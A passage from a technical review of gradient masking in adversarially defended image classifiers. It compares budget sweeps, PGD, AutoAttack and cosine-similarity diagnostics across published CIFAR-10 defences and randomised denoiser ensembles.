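Another piece of their evidence is weaker. At a budget of 16/255, an attack with a substitute network left 7.98% accuracy and PGD left 13.93%. They attribute the gap to increased masking at large perturbations, which conflicts with their premise that the budget does not influence masking. The gap may instead come from the number of steps, since the substitute attack took 100 and PGD took 10. With 100 steps, PGD left only 2.54%.

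### Masking learned from one-step attacks

Adversarial training with a one-step attack can produce masking only near each image. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* cites an explanation from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr et al., 2018). The training aims for a low loss on the examples that the attack produces. A model can reach this by resisting perturbations, or by making the loss so irregular that a linear approximation no longer predicts it and the one-step attack fails.

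In masked models, plots of the loss along the gradient direction show it rising sharply close to the image and then falling again. If the loss peaks at a change of 2/255 and is low again at 8/255, a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 jumps over the peak and lands where the loss is low. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can stop near the peak or turn in a better direction.

This kind of masking can appear suddenly during training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* describes one-step training at 8/255 as extremely unstable and includes two models trained this way, one from before catastrophic overfitting and one from after. The second model was more accurate on unaltered images (78% against 67%) and far more accurate under the one-step attack, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

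The paper tested these and other CIFAR-10 models with PGD at 8/255 and 16/255 and with no limit on the perturbation. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Model | One-step, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unbounded | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| One-step training at 8/255 | 33.5% | 27.5% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
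| The same, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One-step training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One-step training at 16/255, targeted | 57.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |

The paper identifies the last six models as masking their gradients. Unbounded PGD reduced the accuracy of five of them to zero, so a test that looks only for a fall to zero would have missed those five. The accuracy figures move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images, but the pattern is too strong for the small sample to matter much.

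For the three models trained on one-step attacks, the error would do little harm. PGD reduces their accuracy to 3% or less at 8/255, so their PGD curves are nearly correct, and only someone relying on the one-step attack would think them robust. Even a sweep with that attack would reveal a problem with one of them, the untargeted model trained at 16/255, because its accuracy rose with the budget, from 71.0% on unaltered images to 77.0% at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255.

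Feature Scatter, a published variant of adversarial training, is the more serious case. PGD left 67.5% accuracy at 8/255, which overstates robustness by at least 28.5 points, yet unbounded PGD still reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the other warning signs were faint as well. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, left 67.0%, almost the same as PGD, and the one-step attack left only 4 points more than PGD. The slow decline at intermediate budgets does stand out. Between 8/255 and 16/255, Feature Scatter lost 6 points, while two other published defences with similar PGD accuracy at 8/255 each lost 28.

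The defender trained the model with gradient clipping in the ordinary way, but limited the size of the gradients used to update its weights. Its PGD curve falls through 11.5% and 4.0% to zero, which is not a suspicious shape, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero at 8/255. The evidence against it came from comparing attacks at a single budget.

### Measuring the gradients near the image

A large budget tests the wrong region, so one alternative is to examine the gradients within the small budget directly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes several measures and finds two especially useful. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. One compares the perturbation from a one-step attack with that from 10-step PGD. The other, called PGD collinearity, compares PGD's perturbations after successive steps. Low values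 mean that PGD changed direction between steps, so the gradient at the original image was a poor guide.

A third measure, linearisation error, compares the model's actual score for its predicted class with a straight-line prediction based on the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat{l}(x') - l(x')|}{|l(x')|}\right]$$

Here l(x′) is the score at the perturbed image x′, and l̂(x′) is the prediction from the score and gradient at the original image x. Results at 8/255 were as follows:

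| Model | Similarity of one-step and PGD perturbations | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| One-step training at 8/255 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| The same, collapsed | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 |

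All three measures distinguish Feature Scatter from the published defences that the paper considers unmasked, whose similarity scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.77. They need much less computation than AutoAttack, and they measure how much masking there is instead of giving a yes or no.

But the undefended network scores as badly as the masked ones, even though PGD breaks it easily. The measures therefore detect an irregular loss, which is suspicious only in a model that appears to resist attacks. The paper adds that scores depend on the architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust model of the same type for comparison.

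Good scores don't rule out masking either. The similarity measure takes the PGD perturbation as the best direction, so it can't detect when PGD moved in the wrong direction. In the hidden-interval example, the one-step attack and every step of PGD move the pixel in the same direction, so both similarity measures would give a perfect score of 1.

A plot of the loss under one-step attacks of increasing size has the same limitation. Addepalli and colleagues used this check alongside their budget sweep and found that the loss rose linearly. The plot would show if the loss peaked close to most images and then fell, but it averages over images and follows only one direction from each.

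### A sweep without a control

Addepalli and colleagues' paper on ACAT and DAJAT describes a model that could have served as a control for the budget test. They trained DAJAT at a fixed budget of 8/255 instead of raising the budget gradually. On a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD dropped suddenly after epoch 87, while accuracy on unaltered images rose. They attribute the drop to gradient masking. At the end of training, this model had 31.01% accuracy under the gradient-based attack GAMA, compared with 56.98% for the version with a rising budget. On the smaller ResNet-18, the two versions were almost equal, at 51.17% and 51.37%.

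The masking here worked against the two-step attack used in training, but longer attacks at 8/255 exposed it without a sweep across budgets. The paper's sweep covers only ResNet-18 models trained with a rising budget. Running it on the wide fixed-budget model would have shown whether the test can tell a masked model from an unmasked one. If 7-step PGD reduced the accuracy of both to zero, the fall to zero would not be evidence for or against masking. That outcome is likely because five masked models reached zero under unbounded PGD.

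The paper's better evidence that DAJAT is not masking gradients comes from attacks at the budget in question, 8/255. The ResNet-18 model's accuracy at that budget was 51.71% under GAMA and 51.48% under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. For the earlier defence by Addepalli and colleagues, the figures were 51.40% and 50.88%. If the gradients were misleading, the gradient-free attack would probably lower accuracy by more than about half a point.

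Ordinary PGD overestimates DAJAT's robustness. Increasing the number of steps from 500 to 1,000 lowered accuracy only from 55.21% to 55.20%, so the attack had apparently converged. With 50 steps and 1,000 random restarts, accuracy was still 54.55%, about 3 points higher than under AutoAttack. Even on a model with no sign of masking, an attack can stop improving before it has found every adversarial example.

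### Ensembles that defeat AutoAttack

Agreement with AutoAttack is not conclusive either. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built models that resisted nearly all of AutoAttack without being robust. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around one millionth. The combined model was as accurate as the original classifier on unaltered images. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced its accuracy by only a few percentage points, but an attack with a substitute gradient succeeded almost every time.

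This is surprising because nothing in the design obviously destroys the gradient. The denoiser is fully differentiable, and it has a shortcut connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through a network. Boytsov and colleagues report that the recipe worked every time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Gradient-free attacks were partly effective against these models, so the defence adds randomness. It uses an ensemble of three such models and picks one at random each time it makes a prediction or computes a gradient. A gradient-free attack typically changes the image slightly and checks whether the loss has risen. With the ensemble, the loss can change between two queries simply because a different model was used, which makes it hard to tell whether the change to the image helped. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models, but that version contains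 only gradient-based attacks, which the masking defeats.

The CIFAR-10 ensemble with adversarially trained classifiers behind its denoisers kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack designed for the ensemble. The 99% confidence intervals are ±2.5 and ±3.6 points, far too small to explain the gap. Similar ensembles with ordinary classifiers had almost no accuracy under the adaptive attack.

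Boytsov and colleagues' threat model sets one ℓ∞ budget for each dataset, and their headline figures do not cover a range of budgets. A PGD curve would probably have raised suspicion at small budgets, because accuracy barely falls before the standard budget, whereas the standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Shaeiri and colleagues lost 34 points by 8/255. Accuracy at large budgets is harder to predict. Ordinary classifiers cope badly with large perturbations of any kind, so accuracy might fall a long way even if the gradients did not help the attack. If it reached zero, an evaluator who relied on the end of the curve would approve a model with almost no robustness at the standard budget.

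The defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a similar case. According to Räber and colleagues, its designers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan, claimed in 2024 that it had beaten the RobustBench leaderboard, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that it was still very vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* disputes how attacks on this type of model were implemented, so the extent of the vulnerability is less certain than Räber and colleagues suggest. Their summary mentions no budget sweep, so it does not show whether one would have exposed the problem.
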